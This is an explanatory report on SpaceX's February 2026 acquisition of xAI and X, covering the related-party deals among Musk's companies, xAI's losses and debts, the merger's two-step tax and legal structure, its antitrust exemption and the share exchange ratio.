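# SpaceX's acquisition of xAI, February 2026

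## SpaceX, xAI and X before 2026, and their dealings with one another

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, the American rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI, the artificial intelligence company behind the Grok chatbot. Elon Musk founded and controlled both. SpaceX paid in its own shares, on terms that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and Musk presented the deal as a step toward AI data centers in orbit. The deal included X, the social network formerly known as Twitter, which xAI had bought ten months earlier in a similar exchange of shares. xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026 and to SpaceX Super Intelligence in October.

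For more than two years before the 2026 merger, Musk had been moving chips and money among SpaceX, xAI, X and Tesla, the listed carmaker he also runs. The prices in the merger depended partly on those dealings.

### The companies

SpaceX has been in business since March 2002. Its main rocket, Falcon 9, has a reusable first stage that lands after launch. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, reports that Falcon 9 launched 165 times in 2025, more than half of all orbital launches in the world that year. Many of those launches carried SpaceX's own satellites. Its internet service, Starlink, uses about 9,000 satellites in low orbit and had about 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026. The business segment that includes Starlink brought in $11.4 billion in 2025, compared with $4.1 billion for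 the segment that includes the rockets, so by revenue SpaceX was more an internet provider than a launch company. Starship, the much larger rocket on which the orbital data center plan depends, was still making test flights.

xAI is far younger. Musk registered it in Nevada in March 2023, with eleven researchers as co-founders, and released the first version of Grok that November. The company was a late entrant against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which Musk had co-founded in 2015 and whose board Musk left in 2018. It tried to catch up by building very fast. Colossus, its data center in Memphis, Tennessee, took 122 days to construct. At the end of December 2025 xAI bought a third building in Memphis and announced plans for at least a million AI chips there.

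X had the most troubled recent history of the three. Twitter went public in 2013, and Musk took it private in October 2022 for $44 billion, including $13 billion in bank loans. Musk then cut much of the staff, and advertisers left. Revenue fell from about $5.1 billion in 2021 to a reported $2.9 billion in 2024, according to *All in the Family*, a presentation by Jeff Davis (2025) for the valuation firm Mercer Capital. X was still attractive to an AI company because it had a constant supply of new human writing for training models and hundreds of millions of users to whom xAI could offer Grok.

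### Shares, valuations and gigawatts

A share is a slice of ownership in a company, and it usually carries a vote. SpaceX has one kind of share with one vote and another with ten. Musk holds nearly all of the ten-vote shares, so he has a much larger part of the votes than of the company's value.

After a company first sells shares to the general public, in an initial public offering, its shares trade on an exchange at a public price, and it must publish regular accounts. SpaceX, xAI and X were all private throughout 2025, so they had no such price and no duty to disclose their finances. Ortutay (2025) pointed out the lack of a disclosure duty for xAI and X in *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion*.

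A private company's "valuation" is therefore an extrapolation, made by multiplying the price someone paid for a few shares by the total number of shares. In November 2024, by Davis's figures, investors paid xAI $6 billion for new shares, at a price that valued the company at $44 billion before the investment and $50 billion with the new cash included. These investors owned 12 percent of the company, and the price they paid was used to value the other 88 percent, which nobody had offered to buy.

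Such valuations can swing widely. Fidelity, a fund manager that had invested in X alongside Musk, estimated at the end of September 2024 that its stake had lost 79 percent of its value in two years. Within six months, X was selling new shares at a valuation that, including debt, was close to what Musk had paid. Advertisers had begun to return in the meantime, and Musk had taken a post in the Trump administration, but the underlying value of the business had probably not changed nearly as much.

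In an all-stock merger, the buyer pays with newly issued shares, so the seller's shareholders become part owners of the combined company. The size of their stake depends on how the two companies' valuations compare. Doubling both valuations would leave every shareholder's stake unchanged, but inflating only one would benefit that company's shareholders at the expense of the other's. When both companies are private, both valuations are estimates, and an error in either shifts wealth between the two groups of shareholders.

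"Compute" is the industry's word for the chip capacity that trains and runs AI models. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and most of them come from the American company Nvidia. Because electricity is often harder to get than chips, companies tend to state compute in terms of the power it uses. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces or what 800,000 American homes use on average. The first Colossus installation drew about 0.15 gigawatts at its peak. xAI aimed to reach nearly 2 gigawatts with the third Memphis building, which for a million chips comes to about 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking.

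### Tesla's chips go to X, December 2023

The earliest well-documented transfer involved hardware. According to an internal Nvidia memo from December 2023, Musk was redirecting 12,000 H100s, a scarce GPU, from Tesla to X. CNBC obtained the correspondence and reported it in June 2024. According to Business Insider's summary of that reporting, *Emails Show Elon Musk Diverted a $500 Million Shipment of Nvidia Chips*, the shipment was worth about $500 million, or some $42,000 a chip, and Tesla was to receive X's orders for the same number, due in January and June, in exchange.

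Tesla and X, both Nvidia customers, swapped places in the queue for its chips. Neither sold anything to the other, and nobody had to put a price on what Tesla gave up, which was several months' use of the chips at a time when some buyers were waiting years. Musk owned about 13 percent of Tesla in mid-2024 and had a majority of the votes at X, so any advantage that passed from Tesla to X went to the company he controlled more tightly.

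Musk said that Tesla had nowhere to plug the chips in and that they would have sat in a warehouse. In a letter to the chair of Tesla's board, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) said this contradicted his earlier statements. He had told Tesla's investors in 2023 that the company would take Nvidia's hardware as fast as Nvidia could deliver it, and in April 2024 that Tesla would go from 35,000 of the chips to 85,000 by the end of the year. Her point has some force against the 2023 statement, but the April plan is compatible with the building having been unfinished the winter before. It is still awkward that Musk judged Tesla's needs while having an interest on both sides, and that he explained the decision publicly only after the memo had leaked.

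In June 2024 a group of Tesla shareholders sued Musk and members of Tesla's board, arguing that xAI competed with Tesla for chips and engineers and that Musk should have created it as a Tesla subsidiary. In July, as Warren recounts, Musk polled X users on whether Tesla should invest $5 billion in xAI, "just to test the waters".

### xAI buys X, March 2025

On 28 March 2025, Musk announced on X that xAI had acquired X. X's shareholders, chiefly Musk, received shares in the combined company as payment. Musk said the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt). At those values, xAI's previous owners would hold about 71 percent of the combined company and X's about 29 percent.

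It is harder to say who arrived at the numbers. Musk was the majority shareholder of both companies. Morgan Stanley, which had been the lead lender for his purchase of Twitter, advised both, and according to Davis it "did not negotiate with itself to establish a ratio". The same law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, represented Musk, xAI and X, according to its notice of the deal, *xAI and X Merge in a $113 Billion Transaction* (2025). An unnamed xAI investor told Reuters that Musk had informed the investors but had not asked for their approval, Greg Bensinger reported in *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*.

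Recent share sales gave both prices some support. xAI had reportedly just raised $10 billion at a valuation of $75 billion, so $80 billion was a small step up. X had sold $1 billion of new shares in February at a valuation of exactly $33 billion. But Musk reportedly took part in that sale, and Davis puts the question of whether it was a transaction between independent parties "in a gray zone". Including debt, X's price was $45 billion, $1 billion more than Musk and the other investors had paid in 2022. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that this was no coincidence.

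X's owners would have received 17 percent of the combined company instead of 29 if the two sides had valued X's shares at half as much. X already owned roughly 12 percent of xAI, which it had received in return for access to its data. Davis estimates that this stake made up $9.6 billion of X's $33 billion valuation, leaving $23.4 billion for the social network itself. If that is right, adding xAI's $80 billion and X's $33 billion counts the stake twice, and the $113 billion valuation of the combined company in Musk's announcement was almost $10 billion too high.

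Few of the people affected seem to have minded. Fidelity and the venture capital firms Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz held shares in both companies, and an investor with the same percentage of each neither gains nor loses from a skewed price. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal of Saudi Arabia, who described his companies as the second-largest investors in both, said he had asked for the merger. The most exposed shareholders were those who had owned only xAI, because the combined company included a shrunken advertising business and its debts. Davis, whose firm sells independent opinions on whether such deals are fair, thought the process had fallen short of normal practice, but saw no litigation and acknowledged that perhaps neither group of shareholders would care.

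### SpaceX and Tesla put money into xAI

In July 2025 SpaceX committed $2 billion to xAI as part of a $5 billion sale of new shares, according to Malay Mail (2025), which carried a Reuters summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Musk had a majority of the votes at both companies. The sale valued xAI at $113 billion, the same figure Musk had announced in March for a swap between two of his companies, but this time the shares were to be paid for in cash. An offering of employees' shares in June had also used that valuation. If outside investors put up the remaining $3 billion on the same terms, that is decent evidence that the price was not absurd, but weaker evidence that SpaceX's other shareholders, whose money was also going in, wanted to own an AI company.

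The payment is now hard to see because SpaceX restated its past accounts after the 2026 merger. The restated accounts treat SpaceX, xAI and X as if they had always been one company, on the ground that Musk had held voting control of each. They therefore leave out transactions among the three as internal transfers.

News of the investment prompted Tesla shareholders to ask why Tesla could not invest in xAI too. Musk replied, "If it was up to me, Tesla would have invested in xAI long ago." He added that Tesla's shareholders would vote on it, Bloomberg reported in *Musk Says Tesla Shareholders Will Vote on xAI Investment* (2025). At Tesla's annual meeting that November, more shares were voted for an investment than against it, with many abstentions. The vote did not bind the board.

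In January 2026 xAI was again the seller when Tesla committed $2 billion to its funding round. xAI had already agreed the price with other investors, at a valuation of about $230 billion. Musk then owned roughly 20 percent of Tesla and still had a majority of the votes at xAI. Tesla's stake became SpaceX stock in the February merger, according to the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher, and SpaceX's prospectus lists Tesla as the owner of 18,990,195 shares, less than 1 percent of the company. Tesla's $2 billion works out to about $105 for each of those shares, compared with the $135 at which SpaceX expected in June to sell shares to the public.

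Musk's companies also bought goods and services from one another. In 2025, Tesla sold SpaceX $147 million of goods and services, including $131 million of Cybertrucks, Tesla's steel-bodied pickup. That sum would buy more than a thousand of them at the full suggested retail price, according to The Star's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links* (2026). xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla the same year, largely Megapacks, the container-sized batteries that steady a data center's power supply. Tesla, in turn, spent $4 million on advertising on X. SpaceX assured investors that its own contracts with Tesla were at least as favorable as those open to unrelated companies, but gave no such assurance when describing xAI's purchases. Antonio Gracias, whose investment firm leased xAI much of its computing equipment, sat on SpaceX's board.

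### What the companies were worth by January 2026

| Date | Valuation of xAI | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $24 billion | Funding round of $6 billion (Warren) |
| November 2024 | $50 billion | Funding round of $6 billion (Davis) |
| February 2025 | $75 billion | Reported funding round of $10 billion (Davis) |
| March 2025 | $80 billion, or $113 billion with X | Share swap with X (Bensinger) |
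| July 2025 | $113 billion with X | Funding round of $5 billion, including SpaceX's $2 billion (Malay Mail) |
| Autumn 2025 | $200 billion with X | Fundraising that preceded the appointment of a new finance chief |
| January 2026 | About $230 billion with X | Funding round that Tesla joined |

The autumn figure appears in Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Names Ex-Morgan Stanley Banker CFO of xAI, FT Says* (2025). The banker, Anthony Armstrong, had helped Musk buy Twitter and now took charge of finance at both xAI and X.

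xAI's valuation had risen almost tenfold in twenty months. Of that increase, $33 billion came from acquiring X, and some came from the cash investors put in at each funding round. Even so, the valuation doubled between July 2025 and January 2026, while the company was losing billions of dollars a year.

SpaceX's valuation also doubled, from $400 billion in the middle of 2025 to $800 billion in December, in share sales by employees and other existing holders. The terms of a merger paid in stock depend on the companies' relative value, which had barely changed. xAI was worth about 28 percent as much as SpaceX in July and about 29 percent in January. The February merger would put it at 25 percent, slightly better for SpaceX's shareholders than the latest private prices implied. This supports the terms to the extent that those prices can be trusted.

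In mid-2025, Davis had named Tesla and SpaceX as companies that might absorb xAI. Davis thought that a deal with Tesla would need much stricter safeguards because Tesla was publicly traded, and that SpaceX seemed more likely to pursue its own stock market listing because its mission was so different. In late January 2026, news organizations reported that SpaceX and xAI were discussing a merger ahead of a SpaceX listing. According to other reports, SpaceX was considering combining with Tesla. Of the three companies, only Tesla had public shareholders and a daily share price against which anyone could check the terms of a deal.

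## What xAI earned, spent and borrowed before the merger

xAI was private, so anyone judging its finances in February 2026 had to rely on leaks. The best-known leaked figure was that xAI spent about $1 billion more in cash each month than its business took in. Bloomberg reported this in June 2025, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Eight months later, The Decoder's *Elon Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO* suggested that this cash burn was the real reason for the merger.

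A fuller leak followed in January 2026. xAI had a net loss of $1.46 billion on revenue of $107 million from July to September 2025, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and cited in The Irish Times' *Musk’s xAI reports $1.46bn quarterly loss* (2026). In the first nine months of the year, xAI spent $7.8 billion in cash, or about $870 million a month. The company had told investors that it was spending its recent funding quickly, according to the Arizona Daily Star's version of the report. Reuters could not immediately verify the figures, and xAI answered its request for comment with "Legacy Media Lies", according to RTÉ's *Musk's xAI quarterly net loss widens to $1.46 billion*.

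The leaks were roughly right about the spending. SpaceX's prospectus doesn't report xAI's accounts separately, but it has an AI segment made up of xAI, Grok and X. That segment had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, or about $800 million a quarter, far more than the leaked quarterly figure of $107 million. The leaked figure probably left out X. Asplund, in *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, estimates that the AI business alone was bringing in $500 million a year by the end of 2025, or $125 million a quarter, which is close to the leaked figure.

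### Revenue and losses in 2025

SpaceX divides its business into three segments, whose 2025 results were as follows.

| 2025, $ millions | Starlink segment | Rocket segment | AI segment | SpaceX in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11,387 | 4,086 | 3,201 | 18,674 |
| Operating profit or loss | 4,423 | −657 | −6,355 | −2,589 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 7,168 | 653 | −1,237 | 6,584 |
| Capital expenditure | 4,178 | 3,832 | 12,727 | 20,737 |

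The AI segment's revenue was $3.2 billion, which some summaries of the prospectus mistakenly give as its loss. SpaceX as a whole made an operating loss of $2.6 billion, but if the AI segment had lost only $3.2 billion, the company would have made an operating profit of nearly $0.6 billion. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* reported a larger loss of $4.9 billion, which is the whole company's net loss and also includes interest and tax.

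Advertising on X brought in $1.84 billion of the AI segment's revenue. The other $1.36 billion came mainly from subscriptions to X and Grok and from selling access to X's data. Revenue grew by 22 percent in 2025, mostly because of subscriptions, but it had fallen in 2024 and was only 8 percent above its 2023 level.

Costs grew much faster. Research and development rose from $1.2 billion to $5.1 billion, and SpaceX attributes most of the increase to the falling value of its chips as they age ($1.7 billion) and to rented computing and data center costs ($1.4 billion). Pay and overhead added about $0.8 billion. The segment also recorded $487 million in restructuring charges for settlements with employees Twitter laid off after Musk bought it. The operating loss quadrupled from $1.6 billion in 2024 to $6.4 billion.

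### From operating loss to cash burn

An operating loss is the amount by which a year's running costs exceed revenue. Those costs include only part of the price of anything the company expects to use for years. If a company pays $5 billion upfront for chips that it expects to last five years, the whole $5 billion counts as capital expenditure right away, but only $1 billion a year, the depreciation, goes into the operating loss. Adding the operating loss to capital expenditure would therefore count part of the cost of the chips twice.

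xAI's operating loss included $3.6 billion of depreciation and similar charges and $1.1 billion of share-based pay, neither of which used cash. Removing these, along with the restructuring charges that SpaceX also excludes, leaves a loss of $1.24 billion, which SpaceX calls adjusted EBITDA. Adding the $12.73 billion of capital expenditure gives an estimated cash burn of $13.96 billion for the year, or about $1.16 billion a month, a little more than Bloomberg's figure of $1 billion. About nine-tenths of the money went into data centers and the equipment in them.

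This estimate leaves out interest and counts equipment only once the company had paid for it. At the end of 2025, the combined company had received $7.1 billion of equipment it had not yet paid for, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. The accounts do not break this sum down by segment, but much of it was probably xAI's, since xAI was doing most of the buying.

### How long the January money would have lasted

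In January 2026 xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion by selling shares. That would have covered about 17 months of spending at the 2025 rate of $1.16 billion a month, but just over seven months at the first-quarter 2026 rate of about $2.8 billion a month.

Both answers assume that xAI had the whole sum at the start of January, which is doubtful. It had already issued $13.5 billion of the new shares by 31 December and may have spent some of the proceeds. It issued another $5.9 billion in the first quarter. Tesla's $2 billion arrived only in March, after the merger, because it needed regulatory approval.

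The accounts do not show how much cash xAI itself had, but they allow a rough estimate of how much its cash grew in 2025. It sold $2 billion of shares to SpaceX and $17.9 billion to other investors, borrowed $5 billion, and raised another $4.5 billion through a deal involving its chips. That brought in about $29 billion, while spending and interest came to between $15 billion and $16 billion. By that estimate, xAI's cash grew by roughly $13 billion over the year, although it would soon need part of that to pay for equipment it had already received.

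SpaceX's own $2 billion investment in xAI shows up only in a footnote. In its mid-2025 funding round, xAI issued 175 million shares at $36.56 each. SpaceX's accounts now count only 120.1 million of them as having been outstanding, because SpaceX held the other 54.9 million, which cost almost exactly $2 billion. Other investors paid about $4.4 billion at the same price, more than the $3 billion implied by press reports at the time. SpaceX also appears to have spent $600 million in 2025 buying xAI shares from an existing shareholder, in which case none of that money went to xAI.

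### What xAI owed

At the end of 2025 the combined company had $22 billion of debt, not counting ordinary equipment leases. Nearly all of it came from xAI and X. SpaceX had its own $1.5 billion credit line but borrowed nothing on it that year.

| Debt | Owed at the end of 2025, $ millions | Effective interest rate | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main loan from the 2022 purchase of Twitter | 6,504 | 12.4% | October 2029 |
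| Loan that replaced the other Twitter loans in 2025 | 5,966 | 9.8% | October 2029 |
| xAI's bank loans of June 2025 | 1,990 | About 12% | June 2030 |
| xAI's secured notes of June 2025 | 3,000 | 12.5% (stated rate) | June 2030 |
| Chip deal with Valor, November 2025 | 4,507 | Not given separately | In installments |
| Other | 82 | Various | Various |

Musk's purchase of Twitter added $13 billion to the company's debts, and nearly all of it was still outstanding more than three years later. The loans and notes of June 2025 added another $5 billion, at about the same time as the share sale in which SpaceX took part.

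The Valor deal was a sale and leaseback. An xAI subsidiary called CTC sold chips and related hardware to Valor Equity Partners, the investment firm of SpaceX director Antonio Gracias, and rented them back. CTC received $4.5 billion upfront and would repay it through the rent, with xAI guaranteeing some of the payments. CTC kept too much control of the hardware for the deal to count as a sale under accounting rules, so the cash is treated as a loan and the chips remain among the company's assets. In January 2026, CTC agreed to a second such deal with Valor, which added $5.4 billion of debt.

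At the rates in the table, interest on the Twitter loans and xAI's own loans and notes cost about $2 billion a year, equal to more than 60 percent of the AI segment's revenue. The segment's operating loss excludes this interest. Merging with a stronger borrower could reduce the interest considerably, and in March 2026 SpaceX replaced all of these loans and notes with a single loan at an interest rate below 5 percent.

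xAI's debts were not an immediate threat to the company. Only $560 million of principal was due in 2026 and $858 million in 2027, and the large repayments began in 2029. SpaceX estimated that the secured notes, which had a face value of $3 billion, were worth $3.17 billion at the end of December. Notes close to default would normally be worth much less than their face value, though SpaceX's estimate is weaker evidence than a market price because it comes from a model based on the interest rates of recent borrowing.

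### Was the merger a lifeline?

Uptime Institute's *Musk's moonshot project faces astronomical challenges* (2026) reports that when Musk announced the merger, some observers thought it had been inevitable and others saw a cynical way to secure financing for xAI and X. The second view had a good deal of support in the press. The Next Web's *SpaceX and xAI* called the merger "a bailout disguised as synergy". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars of debt, well-funded rivals and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. The capital markets publication IFR wrote that xAI "desperately needs cash", and quoted a critic who thought SpaceX's shareholders should be furious that xAI could now use their company's high valuation to pay its bills.

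The AI segment as a whole does not seem to have depended on Musk's other companies for revenue, despite claims that xAI did. Its $3.2 billion in revenue excludes sales to SpaceX, and Tesla's advertising on X was tiny by comparison. Grok alone may have been more dependent, because it had few large corporate customers. The Decoder cited a survey of 100 chief information officers in which 78 percent used OpenAI's models and 44 percent used Anthropic's, while xAI did not register. Andreessen Horowitz, which ran the survey, had invested in xAI, so it had no obvious reason to make the company look bad.

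xAI's rivals were also losing money, but they had more to show for it. By Asplund's figures, OpenAI was burning about $10 billion a year with revenue running at $20 billion, and Anthropic $5.2 billion with revenue of $9 billion. xAI's burn was larger than either, on revenue of about $3 billion. Private investors had accepted this so far, but at $250 billion the merger valued xAI at 66 times its annual revenue by Asplund's estimate, compared with 25 times for OpenAI and 19 for Anthropic. To keep raising money on its own, xAI would have had to find investors willing to pay that sort of price again, perhaps within the year.

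The best argument against the theory that the merger was a lifeline for xAI is that the company had raised about $20 billion at a valuation of $230 billion only weeks earlier. A company about to run out of money does not usually get terms like that. By Asplund's count, xAI had raised some $42 billion since its founding. Some investors may have already expected SpaceX to step in, which would make the latest round weaker evidence of what xAI could have done alone, but nothing in the accounts shows this.

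Revenue growth is a weaker counterargument. Asplund writes that xAI's annual revenue rose 38-fold, from $100 million in 2024 to $3.8 billion at the end of 2025, but only the later figure includes X. The prospectus includes X in both years and shows growth of 22 percent. Asplund estimates that revenue from the AI business alone grew fivefold to $500 million a year. That growth is more impressive, but a year of that revenue would have covered less than two weeks of xAI's burn at the 2025 rate.

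Asplund also makes a strategic case for the merger. He writes that xAI owned more computing capacity than any AI developer except Google and had shown that it could build data centers unusually fast. If SpaceX put data centers in orbit, xAI would be its first customer, before outside companies were ready to commit. But the two companies could have worked together by contract without merging, as SpaceX already did with its rocket customers.

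SpaceX's existing business had no spare cash in 2025 for xAI, which needed $14 billion a year. On the same rough measure of cash used above, the Starlink segment produced about $3 billion more than it invested that year, while the rocket segment used about $3.2 billion. SpaceX could instead offer xAI easier access to other people's money, through cheaper loans and above all through a stock market listing. The critic in IFR therefore seems closer to the truth than the critics who assumed that SpaceX's existing business could pay for xAI. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials*, for example, describes Starlink as effectively subsidizing xAI's spending.

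The listing would benefit xAI's investors even if xAI had needed no more cash, because they would receive shares they could eventually sell on an exchange. The people who had helped Musk buy Twitter would benefit in the same way. Asplund sees a precedent in Tesla's $2.6 billion purchase of SolarCity, a solar power company that Musk chaired, and thinks Musk tries to keep investors in his projects from losing money.

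The accounts make a financial emergency in February 2026 unlikely, but they also show that xAI could not have kept building at its 2025 pace without repeatedly raising large sums. They cannot show which of these considerations mattered most to Musk. His stated reason, the move to orbit, is also less separate from the financial one than the press coverage implied. Satellites and rockets for orbital data centers would cost a great deal before they earned anything, so the move would have increased xAI's need for outside money.

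## 31 January to 2 February 2026: the terms of the merger and its record size

SpaceX and xAI signed their merger agreement on Saturday, 31 January 2026, and closed the deal on Monday, 2 February. The agreement became public only when SpaceX filed its prospectus that spring. Until then, accounts of the terms came from unnamed people close to the deal, and a few mistakes are still repeated.

SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) is short for a contract of this size. It has no rules on how xAI had to run its business between signing and closing, presumably because that period was a weekend. Neither company could back out without the other's consent. xAI's statements about its own affairs lapsed at closing, so SpaceX had no claim under the contract against xAI's former shareholders, including Musk, if a statement turned out to be false. Buyers of private companies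 often hold back part of the price to cover such claims.

### Two mergers in one day

SpaceX first set up two empty companies in Nevada, a corporation called K2 Merger Sub Inc. and a limited liability company called K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC. On 2 February the corporation merged into X.AI Holdings Corp., the parent company of xAI and X, and ceased to exist. X.AI Holdings became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, and its shareholders' shares became a right to receive SpaceX shares.

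Immediately afterwards X.AI Holdings merged into the LLC, which took the name X.AI Holdings LLC. The corporation whose shares investors had held over the weekend no longer existed. Its assets and liabilities passed to the LLC, which SpaceX owned. Some early descriptions leave out this second merger. Patel's *The $1.25 Trillion Deal That Skipped the Line*, a lawyer's commentary from February, describes xAI as surviving with its corporate identity intact, which was true only until the second merger.

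The first merger was enough to give SpaceX all of xAI. The second was there for tax reasons.

### Postponing the tax

Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) reported three days after the closing that SpaceX had structured the merger to qualify as a "reorganization", which would let xAI investors defer tax until they sold their new shares. US tax law normally treats a swap of one company's shares for another's as a sale, so an investor who had bought xAI shares at $36.56 in mid-2025 would otherwise have owed tax on a gain of about $39 a share without receiving any cash.

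A merger can qualify in several ways. In March, before the agreement was public, TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) compared three that were consistent with the press reports.

| Structure | Main requirement | Difficulty in xAI's case |
|---|---|---|
| Plain exchange of shares | SpaceX pays only in its own voting stock | A single xAI employee paid with SpaceX's cash could disqualify the deal |
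| One merger, leaving xAI as a subsidiary | SpaceX uses voting stock to buy 80 percent control, and xAI keeps substantially all its property | Paying employees in cash could drain too much from a company with large debts |
| Two mergers, ending in an LLC | Stock makes up at least 40 percent of the price | None that was apparent |

The agreement confirms the two-merger structure that TaxProf Blog thought most likely. Both companies agreed to report the deal under Revenue Ruling 2001-46, in which the IRS treats two linked mergers of this kind as one merger directly into the buyer. An LLC with a single owner normally does not count as a separate taxpayer, so for income tax purposes xAI had merged into SpaceX itself. State company law still treats the LLC as separate, with its own debts.

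The extra room for cash was useful because xAI's staff could choose money instead of shares. Under the agreement, this cash was part of the merger price, which would have been hard to fit into a plain exchange of shares. Press reports had suggested that xAI would instead pay staff from its own funds, outside the exchange.

A further, less certain tax benefit is that SpaceX could set xAI's past losses against its own later profits. Federal law restricts this after ownership has shifted by more than 50 percentage points. Musk owned so much of both companies that the merger may not have shifted ownership that far, and TaxProf Blog suggests this may have been one reason to merge before the stock market listing. Another rule could still limit how much of xAI's old losses SpaceX may use. xAI's new losses could also reduce the tax on SpaceX's profits. Neither saving can have been large at first,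 because SpaceX, xAI and X together paid only $154 million in income tax in 2025.

### Keeping xAI's debts in a subsidiary

Large loans often contain a change-of-control clause, which lets lenders demand early repayment if the borrower gets a new owner. xAI and X had billions of dollars of such debt at high interest rates. People familiar with the deal told Reuters that the two-step structure avoided triggering these clauses.

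Even a simple merger might not have given the lenders the right to demand repayment. Matt Woodruff of the credit research firm CreditSights pointed out that the debt contracts exempted "permitted holders", a group that included Musk and his affiliates, and SpaceX was presumably one of those affiliates. Woodruff saw "no realistic possibility" of a default under the structure SpaceX chose.

xAI's lenders did well out of the merger. The company's $3 billion of secured notes traded at 107 cents on the dollar beforehand, at 111 after the first report of the deal, and at 113.5 two days after the closing. That is a gain of almost $200 million on the whole issue. SpaceX had no legal duty to pay the notes, so the buyers evidently expected it to support its new subsidiary anyway, or to pay the notes off early, as it did in March.

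Reuters also wrote that the structure protects SpaceX from any legal liability of xAI, which at the time faced investigations into sexualized images made with Grok. The lawyer it quoted, Gary Simon of Hughes Hubbard & Reed, said only that the target's earlier liabilities do not "necessarily" become the parent's. A claimant with a judgment against xAI can ordinarily collect only from xAI, but any fine xAI pays reduces the value of a subsidiary that SpaceX had just bought with $250 billion of its own shares. The protection therefore matters mainly for a claim too large for xAI to pay. It would also not cover SpaceX's own wrongdoing.

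### How the deal closed in two days

To close, the merger needed a majority of the votes at each company and a separate majority among holders of xAI's preferred shares, the kind issued to investors in its funding rounds. Musk had most of the votes at both companies. The agreement also required that each company's statements be accurate, that neither business had suffered serious damage since 31 January, and that no law or court order blocked the merger. xAI had to supply a routine tax certificate. Its shareholders who had not consented could demand the "fair value" of their shares in cash under Nevada law, but that process began after closing and could not delay it.

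The merger was not conditional on antitrust approval. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before most acquisitions worth more than about $130 million, and then to wait, usually for 30 days. The rules exempt a deal if the same person or entity ultimately controls both the buyer and the target. FTC staff agreed in an informal opinion that a company did not have to give notice of such a purchase because both sides had the same parent.

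The exemption requires ownership of "50 percent or more of the outstanding voting securities", according to the rule as quoted in an FTC (2021) staff opinion. A contractual right to appoint half the directors counts as control elsewhere in the antitrust rules, but it does not qualify a merger for the exemption. In February Patel could not tell whether Musk met the 50 percent requirement at both companies, and neither company would say whether it had filed a notice. SpaceX's prospectus later provided most of the answer, because its restated accounts rest on Musk's majority of the votes at both.

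The public record also suggests that the merger was exempt from notice. Companies that give notice can close before the waiting period ends only if the government shortens it, and the government must publish each decision to do so. The FTC's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026) for September 2025 to January 2026 has no entry for SpaceX and xAI, and neither do the FTC's lists for February and March. Without early termination, the companies would have had to file by about 3 January to close on 2 February, and there is no sign that they did.

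The March list does include investors who were not part of the same "person" as Musk. Tesla and several investment funds, including funds of Valor and DFJ Growth, received clearance for stakes, and each entry names Musk as the other party. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the "acquired person" is whoever controls the company whose shares change hands, even when somebody else is the seller. The entries therefore show that the FTC regarded Musk as SpaceX's ultimate parent, but they are not evidence that he sold anything. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) was probably wrong to interpret them as meaning that Musk was selling shares to these investors.

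The FTC, the Justice Department and the states can challenge a completed merger that reduces competition, even if it was exempt from giving notice. SpaceX launched rockets and sold internet access, while xAI sold AI models and advertising, so they barely competed. Patel sees a possible future case if SpaceX comes to control computing in orbit and denies it to xAI's rivals, but concedes that courts dislike theories about markets that do not exist yet.

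### The price of a share

Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. The agreement put a price of $75.46 on an xAI share for staff who wanted cash, and it used $526.59 as the value of a SpaceX share when working out how many shares to withhold for employees' taxes. The three numbers fit together:

0.1433 × $526.59 = $75.46

SpaceX split its shares five for one on 4 May 2026. Each new share was worth a fifth of an old one, so the exchange ratio is five times higher in new shares.

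| | Old shares | New shares, after the split |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX share at the merger price | $526.59 | $105.32 |
| SpaceX shares received per xAI share | 0.1433 | 0.7165 |
| Value received per xAI share at the merger price | $75.46 | $75.46 |
| Value received per xAI share at the $135 listing price | | $96.73 |

Someone who exchanged xAI shares in February was therefore up 28 percent at the listing price in June.

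At the end of January, xAI had 3.19 billion shares in issue, or about 3.34 billion including employees' options and stock units and shares that investors had agreed to buy but not yet received. At $75.46 each, the 3.34 billion shares were worth $252 billion, close to the reported $250 billion. SpaceX's $1 trillion valuation equals about 1.9 billion old shares, and SpaceX had to issue or promise somewhat under half a billion more for xAI. SpaceX's existing holders thus kept about 80 percent of the combined company, and xAI's received about 20 percent.

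The merger valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Some accounts still wrongly say it valued xAI at $125 billion, possibly a slip for the $1.25 trillion figure. At $125 billion, an xAI share would have been worth about $37, roughly the price in the mid-2025 funding round and half the cash price in the agreement. KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*, a Reuters story from the day of the closing, correctly gave about $527 as the expected price of a share in the combined company. Some accounts still wrongly give $526.59 as the price of an xAI share, which would have made xAI alone worth about $1.76 trillion, more than the two companies together.

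The $75.46 appears to be the share price from xAI's January funding round. Tesla's 18,990,195 new SpaceX shares convert back, through the split and the exchange ratio, to about 26.5 million xAI shares, or $75.46 each for Tesla's $2 billion investment. At that price, xAI's stock was worth $230 billion without the shares sold in the round and $252 billion with them. The new investors' money accounts for the rise in xAI's reported value from $230 billion to $250 billion within weeks, and SpaceX paid no premium over what those investors had paid.

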